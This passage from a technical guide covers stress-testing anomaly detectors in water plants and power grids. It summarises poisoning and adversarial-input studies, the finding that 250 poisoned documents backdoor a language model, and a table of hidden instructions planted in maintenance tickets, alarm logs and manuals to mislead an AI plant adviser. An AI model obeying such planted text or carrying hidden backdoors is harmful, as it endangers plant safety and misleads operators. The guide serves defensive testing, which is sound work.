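They tried both on SWaT, a dataset from a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It contains 51 signals from sensors, pumps and valves, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. *SRLR* (2025), a later paper that uses the data, reports 495,000 records for training and 449,919 for testing, with about 12% of the test records falling within attacks.

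Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsify the reported level in a tank. Four would drain a tank and damage a pump, and three would cause an overflow. In two of the seven, the false level changes by a millimetre a second, while in the others it jumps. The table gives the number of poisoned samples that the simpler method needed. Its last four columns are for different input windows, meaning the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder processes together. "Failed" means the method found no solution within 300 attempts.

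| False level | Alarm threshold | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 tank, slowly rising | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Stage 1 tank, jumps too high | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Stage 1 tank, jumps too low | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| Stage 3 tank, slowly falling | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Stage 3 tank, jumps too high | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
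| Stage 3 tank, jumps too high (another attack) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Stage 4 tank, jumps too low | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

A sample here is a long stretch of false readings covering at least one full cycle of the signal, so planting even one takes time. Still, with a window of two readings, six of the seven attacks needed no more than three samples. Longer windows made poisoning harder, probably because each false reading must be consistent with more of the readings around it.

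The threshold also affected the results. Kravchik and colleagues scaled every signal so that its normal range was 1 wide, so a threshold of 0.2 allows an error of a fifth of that range. At 0.2, both slow attacks needed only one or two samples, whatever the window length. At 0.1, the attack with the slowly falling level succeeded only with the shortest window.

These defences reduced detection performance only slightly on this dataset. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 without false alarms. Kravchik and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real and has a maximum of 1. Lengthening the window from one reading to 30 lowered the score only from 0.846 to 0.828. On artificial signals, they also ran a short-window and a long-window detector side by side. One attack needed eight samples against the short-window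 detector, five against the long-window detector and 62 against the pair.

The study has several limits. The SWaT files contain the false readings from each attack but not the true ones, so Kravchik and colleagues recreated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation. In a real plant, a false level reading would change what the pumps do and therefore the other signals, but the altered recordings don't include these effects. Each detector also monitored only three or four of the 51 signals, which left fewer signals that could contradict a false reading. On the artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times more poisoned data than there was original training data, and an operator might well notice such a long attack.

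### When the plant reacts to the poison

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on two more water datasets. With the shortest window, the simpler method again needed only one sample on each. With the longest, it needed eight samples on the first dataset and failed on the second. The method that works backwards failed on the first but succeeded on the second, so testers should try both methods.

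The 2022 study also used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 20 controllers. Poisoning was much harder here because the controllers reacted to the false readings and disturbed other signals, which could set off the detector or shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. Kravchik and colleagues had to train two extra models, one to predict how the plant would respond and one to predict when it would shut down.

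All four of their attacks then worked, with between 4 and 11 poisoned samples each. In three of them, the poison reduced the number of alarms from between 73 and 276 to zero. In the fourth, it reduced the number from 349 to 71, and the remaining alarms came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help. The plant's safety limits worked, so the attacks stopped production without causing an explosion or a leak. An attacker would need a good simulation of the target plant to copy this. Few outsiders have one, but the plant's own testers may already.

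Poisoning works less well when attackers know less about the target model. Using artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues made poison for an autoencoder and tested it on a convolutional network. The poison did not hide the attack in any of the 70 configurations. But it lowered the second model's residuals about as much as the first model's, so some of the attacks might have gone undetected with a looser alarm threshold. Keeping the window length secret gave less protection, because poison made for a short window usually worked on longer ones too. In the window-length test, the researchers added all the poison at once and didn't check whether it would have set off alarms as it was added.

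### Random errors and planted attack records

A quicker and much weaker test changes training labels at random. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, flipped 5, 10 or 20% of the labels in a power-grid dataset, labelling some attacks as normal events and some normal events as attacks. The average score moved by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the random seed alone could move it by 0.02.

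That result gives little reassurance, partly because these detectors scored only 0.51 to 0.60 before the labels were altered. Random guessing scores 0.50, so they had little accuracy to lose.

Random label flips also leave most of the records an attacker would target unchanged. Suppose a training set has 10,000 records, 100 of which resemble the attack someone is planning. Flipping 20% of the labels at random changes about 20 of those 100, and the model can still learn from the other 80 that this pattern is an attack. An attacker who flips only those 100 labels changes 1% of the data and leaves no correctly labelled examples of the attack. Random flips are a fair test of careless labelling, but a plant shouldn't count them as a poisoning test.

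Many anomaly detectors train only on normal records, so they have no labels to flip. Testers can instead add attack records to the normal data. Ozbek and colleagues tested 11 detectors this way on SWaT, adding attack records equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the clean training data. They used three random seeds, set each alarm limit on untouched data and tested on other untouched data. The table shows results for five of the detectors.

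| Detector | What it measures | F1 without poison | Largest loss of F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence of readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Plain autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a single set of readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| PCA | Error after reducing the signals to a few combined ones | 0.813 | 0.045 |
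| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

A buyer who looked only at scores from clean training data would choose one of the first two. Their scores fell to about 0.44 and 0.40 with 1% of randomly chosen attack records in the training data. The isolation forest's score did not fall, but it had missed 42% of attack records even before the poisoning. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks like a reasonable compromise on these figures.

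Some of the largest losses may be exaggerated. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues sorted individual records into training and test sets at random, so a planted record could come from the same attack as a test record, one second apart. That would hurt a nearest-neighbour detector the most. But an attacker preparing a particular attack would want to plant such records. PCA's small loss doesn't guarantee that it would withstand other poison, because nobody designed this poison to defeat it. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which poison designed for that purpose distorted PCA detectors.

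They also added random noise to some of the normal records, which had little effect on any detector. They tested only one level of noise, and random noise is a different kind of error from a slow, consistent shift like the one at the tank.

### How few records a backdoor needs

Setting an attack budget as a percentage of the training data can be misleading. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence of this in October 2025 for large language models, which learn from huge collections of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean text as the smaller ones.

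In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random word fragments. The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

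The same pattern appeared in later stages of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) so that it answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned documents. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that companies give a model before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

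The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to a tank's anomaly detector. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it does little to contradict the backdoor. But a false water level contradicts every correct record of the same situation, which is probably why the attacks on artificial signals needed so much poison. The tank's backdoor, triggered by two pump starts within a minute, is closer to the language-model case. Testers should therefore set budgets for backdoors as a number of records, such as 10, 50 and 250, and budgets for gradual shifts as a size and a duration.

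### Checks on a finished model

A plant operator who receives a trained model from a vendor, or suspects that an in-house model was poisoned, can look for signs of poisoning. If the training data is available, the operator can begin with an outlier filter, which removes records that lie far from the rest. This works against crude poison, such as a water level of 9 metres in a tank 4.5 metres high. It doesn't work against a shift of 2 centimetres a month, because no single record looks unusual.

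An attacker can also poison data without changing the statistics of any single signal. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) did this with image generators by changing only how often two features occur together. The table applies their idea to 1,000 invented records from the tank.

| | Clean records | Poisoned records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump on, level rising | 450 | 400 |
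| Pump on, level falling | 50 | 100 |
| Pump off, level rising | 50 | 100 |
| Pump off, level falling | 450 | 400 |

In both columns, the pump is on in 500 records and the level is rising in 500, so checking either signal alone would not reveal the change. But a model trained on the poisoned records learns that a falling level while the pump runs is twice as common as it really is. Checking every pair of signals would reveal this. SWaT's 51 signals form 1,275 pairs, which is a manageable number, but an attacker could hide the change among the 20,825 combinations of three signals.

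Mohus and colleagues also describe a filter called Reject on Negative Impact, which discards training records that make the model less accurate. It protects against attacks meant to ruin the model, but like any accuracy test, it can miss a targeted attack because the poisoned records may not reduce ordinary accuracy.

Backdoor scans examine the model itself. Some search for a small change to the input that flips the model's output in many different situations, since a planted trigger would have that effect. Others examine activity inside the network, because poisoned records sometimes form a separate cluster there. Both depend on guessing what a trigger looks like. The tank's trigger is a pattern in time, and a pump that can be on or off in each of 60 seconds has about 10¹⁸ possible patterns. A scanner can't try them all, and one designed to find a small patch in a photograph would not look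 for pump starts. Scans of network activity also need access to the inside of the model, which a vendor may refuse.

A more practical check for a water company is to train a second model only on trusted data and compare the two. Engineers give both models the same inputs and investigate where the outputs differ. At the tank, a model that had learned a 12-centimetre shift would differ from the second model by 12 centimetres on almost every record.

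This comparison fails if the trusted data was already poisoned, because both models then share the error. If the trusted data is two years old, the models may disagree only because a pump has worn. A backdoor also stays hidden unless the inputs happen to contain its trigger. The comparison is still worth making because it can reveal a gradual shift that outlier filters and ordinary accuracy tests miss.

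### A vote that limits the damage

Engineers can prove that a small amount of poison can't change a decision, without knowing what the poison looks like. They divide the training data into 51 separate slices and train one model on each. Every model votes for or against an alarm on each new set of readings, and the majority decides.

Suppose 40 models vote for an alarm and 11 against. Each poisoned record belongs to one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Fourteen poisoned records, each in a different slice, could shift the vote to 26 against 25, which would still sound the alarm, but a fifteenth in another slice could make it 25 against 26 and prevent the alarm. In general, k poisoned records can't change the outcome as long as 2k is smaller than the difference between the two vote counts.

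The proof holds only if the slices are separate. A fixed rule, such as one based on timestamps, must assign each record to a slice, so that adding a record doesn't move others. The models also can't share any component trained elsewhere. If all 51 started from the same vendor's pre-trained model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

For sensor data, the guarantee depends heavily on the rule for dividing the readings. If the engineers assigned readings to the 51 slices in rotation, minute by minute, an attacker who altered a single hour would reach every slice, and the guarantee would offer no protection. With two years of data, they could instead give each model one continuous block of about 14 days. An attacker who falsified six months in a row would then touch at most 14 blocks, too few to overturn a vote of 40 to 11.

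Training each model on only about 2% of the data lowers accuracy. A detector trained only on two weeks in January may flag ordinary summer demand as a fault. Weaker models also disagree more often, and close votes give less protection. A vote of 28 to 23, for example, can withstand only two poisoned slices. As a rough guide to the loss from small training sets, cutting one grid detector's training data from 47,020 records to 2,000 in Islam and Shihavuddin's results lowered its score from about 0.80 to 0.60. Much of that fall probably came from losing near-copies of the test records, and a vote among many models would recover some of it. The loss at a particular plant could be much smaller or larger, so engineers should compare the vote's accuracy with a single model's on their trusted clean set before adopting the method.

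The guarantee covers only training data. An attacker could still use false live readings to make all 51 models give wrong predictions, and the majority prediction may be wrong even without an attack.

### Checks before each retraining

The detector in the 2021 study already excluded any reading that had set off an alarm, and poisoning still worked. A plant that retrains every month therefore needs checks that don't rely on the detector's own judgement. For the tank, with invented limits, they could be:

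1. Compare the month's recorded levels with weekly stick measurements, and stop if they differ consistently by more than 3 centimetres.
2. Look in the historian's log for changes to old records, and find out who made them.
3. Train the new model without putting it into service, and measure its average residual on the trusted clean set. Stop if this has moved by more than 5 centimetres since the original, approved model.
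4. Replay a stored set of attacks in the simulator, and confirm that the water stays below 4.3 metres.
5. Have someone without write access to the historian approve the new model, and keep the old one with its training data.

The third check must compare each retrained model with the original, not with the previous month's. An attacker who adds 2 centimetres a month would never exceed a month-to-month limit of 5 centimetres. Measured against the original, the shift exceeds that limit at the third retraining, when it reaches 6 centimetres. At that point, the highest level the attacker could reach without an alarm is 4.26 metres, which is still safe.

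Natural drift will sometimes trip the same limit. If the stick reading matches the level sensor, the change probably has another source, such as an ageing pressure gauge, and the engineers can approve a new reference model once they have found the cause. If the readings differ, the engineers should inspect the sensor and keep the month's data as evidence, but leave it out of training. Meanwhile the old model stays in service, though it may raise more false alarms than the operators want.

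## Testing with manipulated inputs

A detector trained only on clean records can still give wrong answers when someone alters its live inputs. Testers measure how wrong the answers become by altering inputs themselves, in a simulator or on stored readings. They have to search for the most damaging change, because random trials can miss the one an attacker would choose.

### The test as a search

The search has a goal and two limits:

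maximise L(f(x + δ)) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every signal i, and x + δ in C

Here x is the list of true readings, δ is the list of changes to them, and f is the model. L rises as the model's output becomes more dangerous. The attack budget sets εᵢ, the most the attacker can change signal i, which is zero if the attacker can't reach that sensor. C is the set of readings that the plant would accept as physically possible.

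The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a real set of readings, with a small random change inside the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the output of a slight rise in each signal.
3. Move every signal a small step in whichever direction makes the output worse.
4. If a change now exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit. If the readings break a law of the process, replace them with the nearest ones that obey it. This is the "projection".
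5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 20 times or more, then restart from other random changes and keep the worst result.

Suppose testers try this on the tank's detector (the figures are invented). They scale the pressure and flow signals so that each normal range is 1 wide, and change each signal by up to 0.1 in steps of 0.025. The gradient shows that the expected water level rises by 0.8 metres per unit of pressure and falls by 0.3 metres per unit of flow. Each step reduces the pressure signal and raises the flow signal, lowering the expected level by 0.0275 metres. After four steps from zero, both changes reach the 0.1 limit and the expected level is 0.11 metres too low.

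An attacker who also forges the level sensor can now make it read almost 0.31 metres low without triggering an alarm, because the residual stays below 0.2. The pump would run until the water reached about 4.31 metres, just past the dangerous level of 4.3. The plant fails even though the pressure and flow each moved by no more than a tenth of their normal range.

In a neural network, the gradient varies with the readings, so PGD can get stuck at a change that is bad but not the worst. Restarts make this less likely.

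### When testers can't see inside the model

Without the model's internal settings, testers can't calculate its gradient. They can instead run PGD on a substitute model and feed the resulting inputs to the real one.

*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who does this without querying the real detector. The detector, in a grid control centre, identifies which power lines someone has cut or tampered with. The attacker damages some lines, blocks the measurements from that area, and can alter up to nine measurements from neighbouring junctions, each by at most 25%. The substitute learns from local measurements and from old detector outputs that the attacker has intercepted. The table gives the detector's F1 score on 1,000 test cases for each of two standard grids.

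| | 30 junctions | 118 junctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No altered measurements | 0.774 | 0.749 |
| Random alterations | 0.720 | 0.714 |
| Best attack that queries the detector | 0.535 | 0.656 |
| Attack built on the substitute | 0.517 | 0.627 |

On the smaller grid, altering three measurements was enough to lower the score by 0.22. The detector also began to flag intact lines, raising its false alarm rate from 5% to 50%. Much of the effect came from choosing the right measurements. When Ren and colleagues used the same substitute but picked the measurements at random, the score fell only to 0.714. With 12 or 15 alterations allowed on the smaller grid, however, the attacks that used queries did more damage than those that used the substitute.

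A plant's own testers have an advantage over this attacker because they already have the archive of past outputs. The result is also a reason to protect that archive. Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the detector's confidence scores or reducing their precision, so that an eavesdropper learns less from them.

Alternatively, testers can use queries alone. If the detector reports a score, they can make small changes to the inputs and keep those that move the score towards the wrong answer. If it only reports "alarm" or "no alarm", they can start from altered readings that already produce the wrong answer and move back towards the true readings, stopping just before the answer becomes right again. Either search can take hundreds of queries for each set of readings, so testers should run it on an offline copy.

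### Which readings the plant would accept

Whether an attack works often depends on the set C. At the tank, the change in volume must equal inflow minus outflow. Suppose the tank's base covers 40 square metres and the level is rising by 1 millimetre a second, so that 40 more litres flow in each second than flow out. If an attacker freezes the reported level but leaves the flow readings alone, within a minute the reported level will be 60 millimetres below the level implied by the flow readings. To hide the mismatch, the attacker must also forge the flow readings, and the flow meters may be on another controller.

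Islam and Shihavuddin attacked detectors on simulated power grids with 14 and 118 junctions, where the usual bad-data check was also running. The check flagged random noise and every set of readings that an attack had altered without regard to the power-flow equations, however small the change. A tester who ignored the check would have reported successful attacks that a control room would have rejected.

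They then tested attacks like the one Liu and colleagues described, in which the forged readings obey the grid's physics and all fit one false state. The bad-data check flagged 1.2% of these readings on the smaller grid and none on the larger, the same rates as for untouched readings. The attacks could shift each part of the state by at most a tenth of its normal standard deviation, yet they lowered a neural network's score from about 0.99 to 0.30 on both grids. A detector that gives every record the same label would score 0.33.

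Tests should still include some impossible readings, because some plants don't check for them. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) fooled published detectors with readings that no real process would produce. Their attacker knows nothing about the plant's physics and has only recorded some normal data. The simplest attack holds each sensor's reading at that sensor's average. Another replays old readings. The table shows the share of attack records that each detector caught.

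| What the detector checks | No spoofing | Frozen at the average | Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pattern of one sensor over time | 63% | 6% | 7% |
| Rules mined from all 43 signals | 47% | 0.05% | 1% |
| One sensor against a forecast from its own past | 28% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Three sensors together, at two moments 100 time steps apart | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Frozen readings defeated the mined rules because many of those rules are checked only when something changes, such as a pump starting. Spoofing four of the 43 signals was enough to bring that detector down to about 1%. An operator looking at a trend chart would notice the flat lines at once.

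The last detector resisted manipulation because it compares sensors with one another and over time. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either comparison and retrained it, it missed frozen readings. Only replaying readings from all three sensors defeated the full version, and it still caught 77% when two were replayed. This was an easy case, however, because the detector monitored only three simulated sensors.

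The number of sensors an attacker needs depends on the detector and the attack method. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises two earlier studies with different results. In one, replay attacks worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the monitored signals. In the other, attackers hid real attacks on the SWaT water testbed by altering an average of 2.87 out of 12 sensors. The paper's own attack changes only when messages arrive and leaves their values intact, so a limit on manipulation defined only in units such as metres or bar would not cover it.

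Testers who lack the equations can estimate C from data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for weighted sums of readings that hardly vary in normal operation and makes the attack preserve them. On its measure of attack effectiveness, the method scored 91.2 on SWaT but only 25.6 on WADI, another water dataset. Plants can also use relations mined from data for defence, but an audit in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) found that mined rules flagged only 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks, partly because some stages have no meters that would reveal a false reading. Testers should leave out an impossible input only if they can name the check that would reject it.

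### A units error that flatters the detector

Even testers who apply the right law can apply it in the wrong units. In the small grid from earlier, the second meter responds twice as strongly as the first, so forged additions pass the residual check if they keep that ratio, such as (0.5, 1). Machine-learning software usually rescales each signal by its standard deviation first. If the standard deviations are 1 for the first meter and 4 for the second, and the software enforces the 1:2 ratio on the rescaled signals, a rescaled addition of (0.5, 1) becomes (0.5, 4) in the original units. With true readings of (1, 2), the residual is then about 1.34 instead of zero, and the check detects the attack.

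In *GenAI-FDIA*, Razzaque and Hira (2026) found this error in models that generate false grid measurements for testing detectors. On a 30-junction grid, the error cut the share of attacks that got past the bad-data check from about 55% to under 2%. Correcting the readings in physical units raised the share to 100% without any retraining. A utility that ran the faulty version would have concluded that its grid was nearly immune. A sensible precaution is to first run the whole test on a few attacks that are mathematically guaranteed to pass that check, such as Liu and colleagues' a = Hc.

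### Evaluation choices that decide the result

The main part of Islam and Shihavuddin's 2026 benchmark compares eight types of grid attack detector, six conventional and two quantum. The quantum models ran on a simulated quantum computer. The data are 78,368 records of 128 signals from a testbed with real relays, and 71% of the records are attacks. For most of the attack tests, the researchers condensed the signals to eight numbers.

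The tests used 20-step PGD attacks on models with gradients, with maximum changes from 0.01 to 0.5 standard deviations. They also used attacks built on substitute models and searches with about 600 queries per record. The score is the average of the F1 scores for attack and normal records, and random guessing gets about 0.50.

One of the quantum models looked the most robust when every detector faced attacks built on the same neural network, keeping 89% of its score. It kept 2% when Islam and Shihavuddin attacked it directly, using its own gradient. They list seven such choices, each of which changed a result while the types of model stayed the same.

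| Choice | One result | The result after a different choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to split the records | 0.905 with random records held out for testing | 0.594 with whole files held out |
| How well the substitute fits | Attacks pass 4.6 times more strongly one way between two models than the other | 0.9 times, after fitting the substitute properly |
| Whose gradient to use | Quantum model scores 0.52 under a borrowed attack | 0.01 under its own |
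| What the attack aims for | 0.01 when it seeks wrong answers | 0.44 when it makes inputs look unfamiliar |
| Which change size to report | A conventional model keeps 69% of its score at the largest size | 24% at a fifth of that size |
| Where the query search starts | Typical change needed: 0.57 standard deviations | 4.99, from another random start |
| Whether to compare with noise | The search finds no small change for most of 28 records | Random noise of 0.5 standard deviations flips all 28 |

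The split matters so much because neighbouring records in each file are nearly identical. With random splitting, 46% of test records had a near-copy in the training data, so the detector had in effect been trained on them. The detector scored better against the largest changes than against some smaller ones because it called almost everything an attack, whereas at those smaller sizes it got most answers wrong. A larger budget should never help the defender, since the attacker can still choose a small change, so testers should report the worst result at any size within the budget.

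As in the label-flipping test, these detectors were weak to begin with, so a model that "keeps 89%" of its score may do no better than chance. The seven effects also vary with the data. Three of them reappeared in full on a gas-pipeline dataset, but none of the four that Islam and Shihavuddin checked on the simulated grids did. The effects therefore can't be assumed to hold on other data, but each is easy to check.

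Islam and Shihavuddin set the alarm limits of detectors using all 128 signals so that about 1% of normal records would cause an alarm. A single attack built on a neural network then made three detectors flag 92 to 94% of normal records, while a fourth, a random forest, caught only 1% of the attacks. Operators would have faced a flood of false alarms from three detectors and almost no warning of attacks from the fourth. An average score would not show which detectors failed in which way.

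### A guarantee worked by hand

A search can find a failure but can't rule one out. For simple detectors, arithmetic can. Suppose a detector adds up three scaled readings with the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, and sounds an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. An attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1. To lower the total as far as possible, they reduce the first and third readings and raise the second:

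0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.1

No attack within this budget can shift the total by more than 0.1. If the total is 0.15 above the limit, the alarm will sound despite the attack. If it is only 0.08 above, the attacker can prevent the alarm from sounding by pushing the total to 0.02 below the limit.

In the second case, a margin of 0.08 becomes enough under either of two conditions. If the attacker can't reach the third sensor, the largest shift is 0.07. If the attacker controls all three sensors but a separate physics-based check forces the first two readings to rise and fall together, the largest shift is 0.06.

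### Extending the guarantee to neural networks

In a neural network, the effect of one input on the output depends on the other inputs. Verification software therefore calculates limits on the output that hold for every combination of inputs within a given range for each signal. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how one leading tool does this. The tool replaces the network with a simpler linear formula that is never higher than the real output, then finds the formula's lowest value within those ranges. If that value is safe, the network's output is safe for every input in the ranges.

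If the formula doesn't prove the box safe, it may just be too pessimistic. Suppose the alarm margin has to stay above zero and the formula gives −0.02. The software cuts the box in two and calculates a tighter formula for each half. If both new values are above zero, say 0.01 and 0.03, it has proved the whole box safe. If not, it keeps cutting.

The tool can also prove that the property is false, or run out of time and return "unknown" (*Toward AI Trustworthiness*, 2026). *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which applies the tool to power-grid models, notes that enough computation would always settle the unknown cases. A large network with many inputs may need more computation than anyone can provide.

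A grid operator could use such a tool to check whether any temperature error of up to 4°F could lower its demand forecast by more than its 200 megawatts of reserve. The tool is less useful for the tank's level sensor, because an intruder can forge that reading by any amount, and a proof for changes of up to 0.1 doesn't cover a change of 0.5. The box may also contain readings that could never occur together, so the software can report a failure that no attacker could cause. And the proof covers only one version of the model around one set of conditions, so it no longer applies after a monthly retraining.

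Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network. The plant makes thousands of copies of each set of readings, adds random noise to every copy, and lets the detector's most common answer decide. A small forgery barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change a clear majority. With two possible answers, the majority holds against any change whose total size is below

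σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the share of copies that give the majority answer, minus an allowance for sampling error. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The total size of the changes is the square root of the sum of their squares.

With noise of 0.1 and a 90% majority, the guarantee covers changes up to a total size of 0.128. Changing three sensors by 0.1 each has a total size of 0.173, which would be covered with a 99% majority, where the limit is 0.233. Changing each of SWaT's 51 signals by 0.1 has a total size of 0.714. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all agreed, testers could claim a majority of only about 99.97%, which raises the limit to 0.343. To cover the 51-signal change, they would have to more than double the noise, and a detector working from such noisy readings will miss small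 leaks.

Both methods limit the size of each change but don't account for the physics. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) calls certification for learned detectors "thin". The only guarantee its review found is based on a measure of how well two signals line up in time, not on a physical law.

### False passes

Some defences defeat gradient-based tests such as PGD without stopping an attacker. Suppose a vendor rounds the pressure reading to the nearest 0.05 before it reaches the model. A slight change in pressure then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, PGD leaves the input unchanged, and the tester records a perfect pass. An attacker can still find the next rounding step in minutes by trying a few values. Testers can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, and should also run a query search. Detectors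 built from decision trees have no usable gradient either. In the benchmark, an attack transferred from another model left one of them with a score of 0.34, but a query search lowered it to 0.09.

An attack may have failed for technical reasons if random noise does more damage than PGD, a query search beats a search with full access to the model, or even an unlimited budget can't fool the model. Islam and Shihavuddin saw a mild case of this when they tested a defence that adds noise to the inputs. Gradient attacks left the defended model with a score of 0.161, while a query search left it with 0.110. Another defence, which trains the model on attacked records, seemed to raise one model's score under attack by 0.34, but in eight of ten runs the defended model did little more than label every record an attack.

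Testers also need adaptive attacks, which change when the defence does. When Erba and Tippenhauer replaced all readings with random noise of a realistic size, the detector with the mined rules caught slightly more than before, 49% instead of 47%. They then looked at which rules had fired, found that these depended on the states of pumps and valves, and reported states that the rules did not cover. The detector then caught only 5%. If a plant adds a flow-balance check, testers should rerun the search with that check included in C instead of replaying last year's attacks.

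Accuracy scores can mislead even when no defence is involved. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) altered SWaT attack records with a method that changes the most influential signals first. They added 112,480 altered records to normal data, trained three detectors on the mixture, and reported 95% accuracy on the original attack data. But 88% of the records in that data were normal, so one detector, a random forest, had an accuracy of 88% without catching any attacks. The best detector raised no false alarms and caught 34,060 of 53,900 attack records, or 63%.

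The altered records also came from the same attacks that Mustafa and colleagues used for the final test. The study therefore gives some evidence that training on altered attacks helps a detector recognise the originals, but it doesn't show how the detectors would perform against an attack designed against them.

Most of these studies count wrong labels, which doesn't show how often an attack would cause a flood. The tank's detector runs once a minute, and the water rises 60 millimetres in that time. An attacker who starts at 4 metres has to fool five checks in a row to use up the 300-millimetre margin. If each attempt succeeded 74% of the time and the attempts were independent, all five would succeed 22% of the time. In practice one good forgery may fool every check, so testers have to run the whole sequence and record the true water level.

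Results from a simulator may not hold on real data. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) designed attacks for a simulated chemical process and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, conventional statistical detectors had a 100% detection rate on six of seven simulated attacks. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural networks did worst.

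### Instructions hidden in logs, manuals and tickets

A language model that advises operators reads maintenance tickets, alarm logs and manuals, and it can treat text in them as instructions. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that hides malicious instructions in outside material that the model later reads. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the model, so a contractor who can add a note to a ticket may be able to carry out the attack.

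Testers can plant such text in a copy of the plant's documents and connect the adviser to a simulator. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage computer networks, is a useful template. It puts the attack in the tickets, alerts, logs and operating instructions, never in the operator's own request. It also includes legitimate, properly approved changes, because an adviser that refuses everything would pass a test made only of attacks. The table adapts this approach to the tank.

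| Where to plant it | What the text does | Unsafe result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance ticket | Tells the adviser to report the level sensor as faulty | Operator ignores a true alarm |
| Alarm log | Imitates a system message that closes the alarm | Summary leaves the alarm out |
| Pump manual | Gives the rim height as 4.8 metres, with no instruction | Advice to keep pumping |
| Change request | Asks for a higher alarm limit, without approval | Adviser makes the change |
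| Approved change request | Asks for a genuine, authorised change | Adviser refuses |

For each case, testers should run the same request many times with and without the planted text, because answers vary from run to run, and count how often the advice changes. They should record separately whether the adviser repeated the false claim, recommended an unsafe action, carried one out or warned the operator. If the planted text fails in 60 out of 60 trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it works less than about 5% of the time, but they need new trials for any new wording.

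*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) planted text in the logs that security teams analyse and found that current commercial models resist most direct commands. Testers now learn little from obvious attacks, so tests should include the subtler forms in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), such as encoded text, instructions split into harmless-looking pieces, and strings that an algorithm has tuned against a particular model. That study covers industrial documents and found no earlier research on attacks through them, so nobody has a good estimate of how often such attacks would work in a plant. The false rim height in the manual may be the hardest to detect, because it contains no instructions for a filter to find.

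If the adviser can change settings, the test should include the software that grants permission. In *NetInjectBench*, an approved change counts as useful only if the device, change, approval, maintenance window and request number all match trusted records. Ordinary software can make that comparison outside the model. A forged ticket might lead the adviser to request a higher alarm limit for the tank, but the software would reject the request because it matches no approved change.

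## Testing the model inside the plant

To find out whether the plant is safe, testers have to include the controllers, alarms, protection equipment and operators. Even if a tank's detector catches every forged water level, the tank can still flood because the alarm might appear on a screen that nobody is watching, or the operator might press "stop" while the PLC is in a mode that ignores remote commands. A float switch can prevent a flood even if the detector misses every forgery.

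Starting such a test on a town's water supply would be reckless. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to begin on equipment built for testing, move to more realistic equipment as the system matures, and only then test in production. They describe these stages in a few sentences and don't say when a system is ready for the next one. The table applies the stages to the tank.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | What could go wrong |
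| --- | --- | --- | --- |
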